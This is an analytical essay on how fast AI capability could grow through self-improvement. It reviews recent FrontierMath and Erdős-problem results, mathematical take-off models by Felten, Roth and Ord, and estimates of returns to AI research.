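Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. QbitAI adds that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

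The first and last scores are not directly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Errors in the original set may have kept earlier scores down. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing, along with their solutions. There is little sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

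Even with these reservations, a rise this large in 14 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems can improve only slowly on problems with huge search spaces. But a score on a fixed set of problems also depends on how similar they are in difficulty. If most of them fall within a narrow range of difficulty, a moderate improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

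### The open Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult of 652 open problems, including only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved nearly all of the Tier 4 problems, but their authors already knew the answers, whereas nobody knew whether these conjectures were true.

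Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with larger budgets and different configurations. The table shows every conjecture that Astra solved in any attempt.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks how large the numbers in a set have to be if no two selections from the set add up to the same total. The powers of two have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no set could do better by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved this for a few hundred dollars, after the problem had been open for 95 years.

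The cost per solution is much higher when failed attempts are included. The original test cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, so about 11 times the spending produced only 2.5 times as many solutions. The comparison is rough because some of this money went to solving the same conjectures again.

Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. If every attempt had a 1.7% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would happen only about one time in 20, so the average chance was probably lower. For some conjectures it may have been practically zero, and making progress on them through more attempts at a similar budget would be very expensive.

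Part of the difficulty comes from Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the written version could cite. A model may therefore find the right argument but run out of money while formalising it.

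Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had already tried a broader set of Erdős problems. According to a Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), it solved 9 of 353, for a few hundred dollars per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom count the nine as belonging to seven problems, because some of the 353 statements were parts or variants of the same problem. By their count, the system unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

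The most complex version of AlphaProof Nexus coordinates several agents with an evolutionary algorithm, a method that AlphaEvolve also uses. A simpler agent, which alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean, solved the same nine problems but cost more to run on the hardest. The researchers tested the simpler agent on problems that the complex one had already solved, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 353 the simpler agent would have solved by itself.

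### OpenAI's October results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved hundreds of open maths problems. The company had given its agents about 4,000 problems and reported solutions to 372, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models.

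This is a success rate of about 9%. If the failed attempts had also stopped after three hours, the whole effort would have taken about 32 hours of reasoning per solution. But the failed attempts may have run much longer, and OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. It also left this out in August, when it published solutions to ten problems at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how often it spent that much without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems.

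Mathematicians will need a long time to check the October results. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with proofs that a computer can verify. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, and that none of the three had a Lean proof.

Zvi quotes Aaronson as saying that the release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of search. The conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better approximation for several important problems than existing methods do. If the proof is correct, an AI system has proved a conjecture that human experts had been unable to prove for more than 20 years, and the result strengthens Walsh's claim that some problems are hard even to approximate.

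Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Astra had solved five of these in Epoch AI's attempts. It had made repeated attempts at all but seven of the 63 it did not solve, so it had failed more than once on at least five of the other twelve.

### The same system or a better one

The results in Go, protein structure and mathematics are evidence against the sceptics' inference that a problem is hard to solve because its search space is large. AlphaGo Zero examined a negligible fraction of possible games, and AlphaFold didn't search through folds at all. The solutions to the Erdős problems are harder for a sceptic to dismiss, because the systems had no finished answers to learn from. A sceptic could reply that these solutions may combine known techniques in new ways, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept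 this possibility.

The sceptics have a stronger case about how much more effort it takes to get better results from the same system or method. In Hex, each increase in board size required seven times as much training. With repeated sampling, each further gain takes many times more attempts, and Astra's 172 failures suggest that making more attempts can stop helping.

The largest gains came from replacing the model. More runs of GPT-5 added almost nothing on FrontierMath, yet later models solved nearly all of Tier 4. Astra repeatedly failed on Erdős conjectures that were resolved within weeks, many by another model. A calculation that assumes a fixed system will therefore underestimate progress while better systems keep appearing.

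These results don't count the computing and research needed to develop the better models. If each new model takes many times more of both than the last, the exponential growth in work has moved from solving the problems to building the models. The successes also come mostly from fields where a system can check its work with little computing, by playing out a game or running a proof through Lean, which is not always possible in AI research.

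## How search difficulty translates into take-off speed

If each improvement in AI takes several times as much work as the last, progress slows only if the capacity to do the work grows more slowly than the work itself. Combinatorial explosion concerns how fast the work grows. To estimate take-off speed, we also need to know how fast capacity grows, which in recursive self-improvement depends partly on the improvements themselves.

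### The same difficulty with four growth rates

For a problem that takes 2^n steps, the largest solvable size is

n = log₂ C,

where C is effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

As before, if C doubles every year, n rises by one every year.

Now suppose the hardware is fixed, so C can rise only through better algorithms, and the step from n to n + 1 takes 2^n units of research. A research team of constant size needs twice as long for each step as for the previous one. If the first step takes a year, the first ten take 1,023 years. C rises by the same amount each year, and n grows only logarithmically with time.

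A third possibility is that systems able to solve larger problems are also better at improving AI, so that the percentage growth rate of C is proportional to n:

dC/dt = kC log₂ C.

If C doubles in a year when n is 50, it doubles in about six months when n is 100. In this case n itself grows exponentially.

Finally, growth may follow a power law,

dC/dt = kC^r,

with r above 1. For r = 1.1, each doubling of C takes about 7% less time than the last. These shrinking times add up to a finite total, so both C and n reach infinity at a finite date. Growth of this kind is singular.

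The table compares the four assumptions. In every row n starts at 50 and initially rises at a rate of one step per year.

| How effective compute grows | n after 10 years | n after 14 years | n after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware and a constant research team | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| C doubles every year | 60 | 64 | 100 |
| Growth rate of C proportional to n | 61 | 66 | 136 |
| dC/dt = kC^1.1 | 67 | 101 | infinite from year 14.4 |

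The difficulty of the problem is exponential in every row, so we can't infer the take-off speed from exponential difficulty alone. After ten years the bottom three rows are still close together, so we might not be able to tell from early observations which of them describes our situation.

The top row also applies only if the research team stays the same size. If AI systems do the research, and the amount they do per year is proportional to C, each step takes twice as much research as the last, but the systems also do it twice as fast. Every step then takes the same time, as in the second row.

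### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued for slow growth on the blog of CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. Felten suggested that designing machines might be similar, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence, I, bringing only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. This gives

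dI/dt = k log I.

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found such diminishing returns "very plausible" and thought the burden of proof was on anyone who expects an intelligence explosion.

One problem is the scale. As with Hex, a straight line in Elo ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

A bigger problem is that the equation has design ability determine how many units of intelligence a machine gains each year, when it might instead determine the percentage gain. That would give dI/dt = kI log I, the same form as the third row of the table. Suppose intelligence starts at 100 and initially rises by 5 a year. After a century it reaches about 740 under Felten's equation and about 840,000 under the alternative, even though both contain the same logarithm. We can't tell from the chess record which is right, because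 chess programs don't design their successors.

### Roth's model and reinvested capital

The computer scientist Aaron Roth treats research and intelligence as separate quantities in *Takeoff Speed*. In his model, research accumulates at a rate proportional to the system's intelligence, and intelligence is some function of the research done so far. The speed of take-off depends on that function.

| Intelligence as a function of research | How intelligence grows over time |
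|---|---|
| log R | still below 17 after a million time steps |
| R^(1/3) | as the square root of time |
| R^(1/2) | linearly |
| R^(2/3) | as the square of time |
| R | exponentially |
| R^1.1 | to infinity at a finite date |

Roth concluded that exponential growth requires research on AI to have no diminishing returns at all, which seemed unlikely to him.

The logarithmic row uses the same equation as Felten's model, in which a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, but the two models define intelligence differently. Felten calls the quantity itself intelligence, so intelligence rises a little faster than a straight line. Because Roth uses the quantity's logarithm instead, intelligence in his model almost stops rising, and getting from 17 to 30 takes about 370 billion more time steps.

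A reply to the post objected that research often produces percentage gains, since a clever trick typically makes a system 10% more efficient rather than adding a fixed amount of efficiency. Roth agreed that this makes linear feedback more plausible. The feedback could even be stronger than linear. If every trick added 10% and took the same amount of research, growth would be singular.

The reply also pointed out that Roth's system never acquires more machines. In standard growth models, output depends on both the amount of capital and the level of technology, and the economy can reinvest its output in either. Let K be the number of machines and suppose technology improves only as R^0.1, so that a millionfold increase in research makes each machine just four times as productive. Output is then K × R^0.1. If half of it pays for new machines and half for research, R grows roughly in proportion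 to K, and

dK/dt is proportional to K^1.1.

Growth is singular despite steeply diminishing returns to research because the number of machines also grows. If difficulty rises exponentially, technology improves only as the logarithm of R, and dK/dt is proportional to K log K. This form, shown in the third row of the first table, still gives faster-than-exponential growth.

This is a strong answer to Roth's model, but it assumes that a given amount of output always buys the same number of machines. Chip factories take years to build, and energy and raw materials may become scarce. Even according to the reply, take-off might therefore take years instead of weeks, and the acceleration should end when natural resources become the limit.

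### Sublinear returns and slow exponentials

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed the "hard intelligence hypothesis", which holds that returns to intelligence rise less than proportionally to the resources used to increase it. In one illustration, an early AI takes a month to produce its successor and a later one takes six months, while the gain per generation falls from 50 units of intelligence to 20. In this scenario, a vastly superhuman system would still arrive, but only after a long time.

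The illustration is far more pessimistic than the hypothesis requires. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is AI capability or efficiency, returns are sublinear for every r below 1, but r has to be negative for the same effort to produce smaller and smaller absolute gains. With r = 0.9, A eventually grows as the tenth power of time. If A starts by growing at 100% a year, it reaches 1,024 times its initial level after ten years, which most people would consider a very fast take-off. Under the hypothesis, the percentage growth rate can't rise, but it can be high from the beginning.

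Exponential growth can also be slow. Felten compares it to a savings account that pays 1% interest. *Why AI may not foom* describes a hypothetical AI that matches the world's entire AI research community after 80 years of research. The AI adds one year's worth of research progress each year, so its software improves by 1/80 annually and takes more than half a century to double in quality.

That calculation depends on measuring software quality in years of research. If the efficiency of AI software had doubled every year during those 80 years, an AI working at the researchers' pace would at first keep doubling that efficiency every year. The post also says that twice as much hardware would make the AI improve itself twice as fast, so its owners wouldn't have to wait for better software.

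The post has a more useful test for acceleration. It groups improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software and therefore the speed at which it works. If each tier takes twice as much work as the last, the doublings come at a constant rate. If each takes 1.5 times as much work and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes nine months, the one after that takes less than seven, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If the work triples each time, every doubling takes 50% longer than the last. The work grows exponentially in all three examples, but progress accelerates only when the growth factor is below two.

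### Ord's account of returns to research

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines which kinds of explosive growth are mathematically possible. He starts with semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make 62% more progress. The exponent β, which is positive, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the last.

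With constant labour, growth would therefore be slower than exponential. But suppose AI systems do all the research and A is their computational efficiency. The amount of labour is then

L = P × A,

where P is the physical computing power used for research. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ P^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If P is constant, this has the form dA/dt = kA^r with

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is singular in this model when λ is greater than β. With the values above, r is 1.2. After ten doublings of A, the next doubling would take a constant labour force 2^5 = 32 times as long as the first. But AI labour has grown about a thousandfold by then, which makes research 2^7 = 128 times as productive, so the doubling takes a quarter as long as the first. If β were 0.9, it would take four times as long as the first.

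The value of β describes the difficulty that sceptics have in mind, in which the work for each doubling grows exponentially with the number of doublings. In this model, this difficulty can lead to either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on λ. The values here are illustrative, and researchers would have to measure the real ones.

Ord notes that this is a model of an explosion in labour, because A measures efficiency and not intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research to make themselves more intelligent.

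### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a consequence of choosing a power law. More generally, let dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

Growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date, if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive. The total is 1 when f(A) = A² and A₀ = 1, but it is infinite when f(A) = A log A. With f(A) = A log A, each squaring of A takes the same time, so A might go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the third. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date.

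Ord thinks the A log A equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same equation for a similar reason. But Ord considers this a narrow zone between exponential and singular growth, since even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it.

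The boundary is also sharp. According to the appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, A grows roughly as the thousandth power of time when r is 0.999, while r = 1.001 gives singular growth. No realistic measurement of AI progress could distinguish these two values of r.

### Generation time

Differential equations treat every tiny improvement as speeding up the research immediately. In practice, developers have to finish and train a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and it changes the conditions for singular growth.

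If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version reaches a singularity after one year. If instead each generation takes a year and adds A² to the current level, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but the level is still finite after any number of years. A feedback loop with a fixed generation time can't produce a singularity, however large the gains, because it completes only finitely many turns by any given date. The same is true if the generation time falls but stays above some positive minimum.

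Let T_i be the length of generation i. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

The total time is finite only if T_i, the time generation i takes, falls towards zero quickly enough. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a million of them take 14.4 years, and the total grows without limit. If the first takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. The gains don't have to increase for capability to grow without limit in that time. Adding one unit per generation is enough, and so is adding 1/i in generation i.

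In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of falling generation times. Suppose AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years. If each doubling must take at least one month, the first five still take just under four years. After that, speeds double every month, which is exponential growth of 4,096-fold per year.

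Ord estimates that a system can already redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that designing better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The fast feedback loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements while the rest stays fixed. In the Hyperagents experiment, gains levelled off while the language model stayed the same, which is consistent with this. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a singularity is the normal outcome in these models, whereas it was a curiosity in the continuous ones.

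Under Ord's distinction, singular growth can still be slower in practice than non-singular growth. He compares two loops. In one, generation i takes 1/i years and multiplies A by 2^A, and growth is not singular. In the other, generation i takes 1/i^1.01 years and adds only 1/i to A, and growth is singular. If both start at A = 1, the non-singular loop exceeds 10^600 in just over two years, by which time the singular loop has reached about 3. The singularity comes after about a century. A government or company planning for the next decade would care much more about the non-singular loop.

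Ord doesn't suggest that non-singular growth would be safe. If AI only made AI research ten times as fast, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human pace. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the word "probably".

### How the choice of measure matters

The choice of measure can change the shape of these growth curves, as it did in Jones's recipe model. In the third row of the first table, for example, C grows faster than exponentially while n grows only exponentially.

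Taking a logarithm can't remove a singularity, though. If C exceeds every finite level by a certain date, so does log C, as in the bottom row of the table. Ord calls two measures similar when each grows without limit if the other does. Switching between similar measures doesn't change whether growth is singular, but it can change whether growth is faster than exponential.

Other measures can go to infinity without a dramatic change in what the AI can do. One example is the average number of tasks an AI attempts per failure. A system that fails one task in ten scores 10, and one that fails one in a thousand scores 1,000. If the second system stops failing altogether, its score becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%.

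Ord thinks this applies to the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to track progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite time horizon would be completely reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Even unlimited effective compute might not be enough for tasks whose answers no program can check.

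These problems also make an explosion hard to recognise. Suppose a measure of AI capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in a year, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. No measurement over a limited period can settle whether an explosion is under way, because slow growth at one level of capability can give way to fast growth at another. Ord therefore suggests also tracking how quickly generation times are falling, and requiring leading AI companies to report them.

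### Where growth stops

Ord expects any real intelligence explosion to end before the date at which the equations give infinity. Ordinary exponential growth often ends in an S-curve, for which the standard equation is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

When A is much smaller than K, the second term has little effect and growth is nearly exponential. When A reaches half of K, the second term halves the growth rate, and as A approaches K, growth slows toward zero. Ord suggests that growth faster than exponential could level off in the same way.

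*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* illustrates the limits of explosive growth with smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew rapidly from 2010 until the market became saturated around 2015. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the available energy, the best possible silicon chips, the best possible neural networks and a shortage of training data in some fields. An explosion could also stall much earlier because of a limitation in the AI that started it, so it wouldn't necessarily produce a near-perfect reasoner.

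He describes a plausible course of events in which human researchers first drive steady exponential growth. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. This assumes that each generation improves AI by a similar percentage, which is the kind of assumption sceptics dispute.

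Exponential difficulty limits how far growth can go more firmly than how fast it gets there. If effective compute can never exceed a trillion times its present level, then for a problem that takes 2^n steps, the largest solvable n can rise by only about 40, whether compute reaches its ceiling in a year or a century. A reformulation that needs fewer steps would raise this limit.

A fast take-off could therefore stop at a modest level, and a slow one could continue far beyond human ability. For each position, the table lists the speed and the stopping point separately.

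| Position | Speed of take-off | Level at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's N² law with fixed computing | Each percentage gain is smaller than the last | Four times the ability of the original human team |
| Exponential difficulty, with computing that doubles every year | Linear growth in the size of solvable problems | Wherever computing stops growing |
| Chalmers's proportionality thesis | Equal gains per generation, so the speed depends on the generation time | The edge of the class of systems to which the thesis applies |
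| Felten | Barely faster than linear | No limit in the model |
| Roth, with diminishing returns | Slower than exponential | No limit in the model |
| Reply to Roth about reinvested capital | Singular in the model, over years instead of weeks | Where natural resources become the limit |
| Hard intelligence hypothesis | Each generation takes longer | Possibly far above human level |
| *Why AI may not foom* | Exponential or slower, perhaps with decades per doubling | No limit in the model |
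| Ord | Faster than exponential until generation times stop falling, then exponential | An unknown ceiling, possibly well below the limits of intelligence |

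## What has been measured about returns to AI research

If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, their progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. This happens when λ, the effect of adding researchers, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Economists have tried to estimate λ and β from the history of research. Ord would count a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but not proof.

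### Chips, drugs and crops

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that research productivity, the amount of progress a given amount of research produces, falls over time. In semiconductors it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years only because the industry put about 18 times as much research into each doubling in 2014 as in 1971.

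In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses this result to argue against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a small decline becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement.

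Even better researchers face harder problems as the easier discoveries are used up. But progress also depends on the number of researchers, which grows with each advance in a self-improvement loop. Bloom's figures for chips show how much this can change the conclusion. The transistor count doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes about 21.5 doublings, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. So each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If transistors had done the research, with effort rising in proportion to their number, progress would have accelerated dramatically despite falling research productivity.

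People did most of the work, and a chip with twice as many transistors didn't double the number of chip designers, so progress didn't accelerate. This also explains why the doublings in Naam's Intel example never came any faster. The chip data establish that β is positive, but a sceptic needs β to be larger than λ, and the data don't establish that.

Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but making AI research ten times faster would be an enormous change. He accepts that falling productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude, so he could be right and AI progress could still speed up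 a great deal.

### Estimates for AI software

The chip calculation works for software too. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort. If both have been growing steadily, this ratio equals λ/β, so it exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the rate at which AI software improves with the growth in research effort needed to improve it, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that the software probably improves faster than the required effort grows. In their model, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create much more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

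The same history implies a slowdown if the research team stays the same size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites both Eth and Davidson and a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI for that conclusion. This is consistent with the acceleration Eth and Davidson describe, which depends on better software adding to the workforce.

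Neither growth rate is well known, though. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but many of those people aren't researchers. Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree much more. A rate of threefold a year means that reaching the same capability takes a third as much training computation as it did a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures:

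- Anson Ho and colleagues estimated threefold a year in 2024, for pretraining only.
- Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in 2025, for the whole process of building a model.
- Ho estimated tenfold in 2026, also for the whole process.
- Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, for pretraining.

The table gives the ratio that each figure implies.

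| Algorithmic progress per year | Ratio if effort doubles each year | Ratio if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Plausible inputs give anything from a clear slowdown to a strong explosion. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since pretraining is only one stage of making a model. Another part arises because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement in capability that growth in training computation doesn't explain, so any error in the computation figures ends up in the estimate. For models since 2024, outsiders have little reliable information on how much computation developers used.

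A ratio below 1 for software wouldn't settle the matter either, because AI can improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, in an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth reach a singularity within six years. The six years are counted from the full automation of software research, not from today.

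### Progress that depends on scale

Ten years of improvement at Gundlach's two rates would make training 58 times as efficient at 1.5-fold a year, or about 9,500 times as efficient at 2.5-fold. If most of the gain appears only in very large training runs, a company that improved its algorithms without adding hardware would get much less than the headline rate.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula for capability,

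C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing until T grows too. In such a world, automated researchers would soon have a stock of brilliant algorithms that they couldn't use.

The same paper replies that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more hardware every year. A company stuck with fixed hardware would look for different improvements, as university laboratories already do. Some progress at small scale has also been fast. The training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. That rate does not fit well with Gundlach's figure for small models.

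### Can researchers replace experiments?

The ratios above treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or AI systems to design them. An intelligence explosion in software would increase the number of researchers much faster than the number of chips. Even *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which urges governments to prepare for one, acknowledges that limits on computing or data may slow it.

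How much they would slow it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research effort is

R = [sL^ρ + (1 − s)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments and s is the weight of labour. For a rough value of s, we can use an estimate that Cunningham's group cites, that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. The table holds E fixed and increases labour alone.

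| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 126 times |

In the first row, a thousand times as many researchers get about half as much done again. In the last row, they come close to making computing power irrelevant. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^s × E^(1−s).)

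In the middle row, doubling labour raises effort by only 26%, so efficiency has to double three times per doubling of effort before progress accelerates on fixed hardware. Only one entry in the earlier table is that high, and it assumes that effort doubled each year. That assumption is hard to defend if computing counts as effort, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

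Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the final training runs. If results from small models carry over to large ones, extra researchers can learn more from the same chips by choosing their experiments better. If they don't, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer and fewer relevant experiments, and choosing them better can't make up for the loss.

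AI companies spend heavily on experiments. By one estimate that the paper cites, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. A company would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if its researchers could manage without them. But the estimate comes from a time when good researchers were scarce and expensive, so it doesn't show how the company would work if it had a million of them. The best evidence would come from randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing, which is costly. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead.

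In July 2026, Tom Cunningham and others at METR measured something close to this on a small task. They compared how well people and AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% of improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact amount at which progress stopped means little, but Astra's failed attempts at Erdős problems showed a similar pattern.

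Naam makes the same point about agents working in parallel in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones, and that the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from parallel agents than he finds in experiments. He admits that there are few experiments so far, and that none involves anything like a million agents.

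### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into one calculation. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the human workforce and the hardware stopped growing. For this, they multiply three numbers:

return to research effort × increase in effort per unit of AI capability × increase in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Call the product the strength of the loop.

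They set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more training computation, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

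Nobody has measured the second number properly, but it can be estimated roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% required in the model. Cunningham's group therefore judges that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, and considers the fourfold figure very likely too high.

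The result depends heavily on the inputs, so the next table repeats the calculation with other values. The lower productivity gains in the table are the two ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Loop strength if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Loop strength if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
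| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

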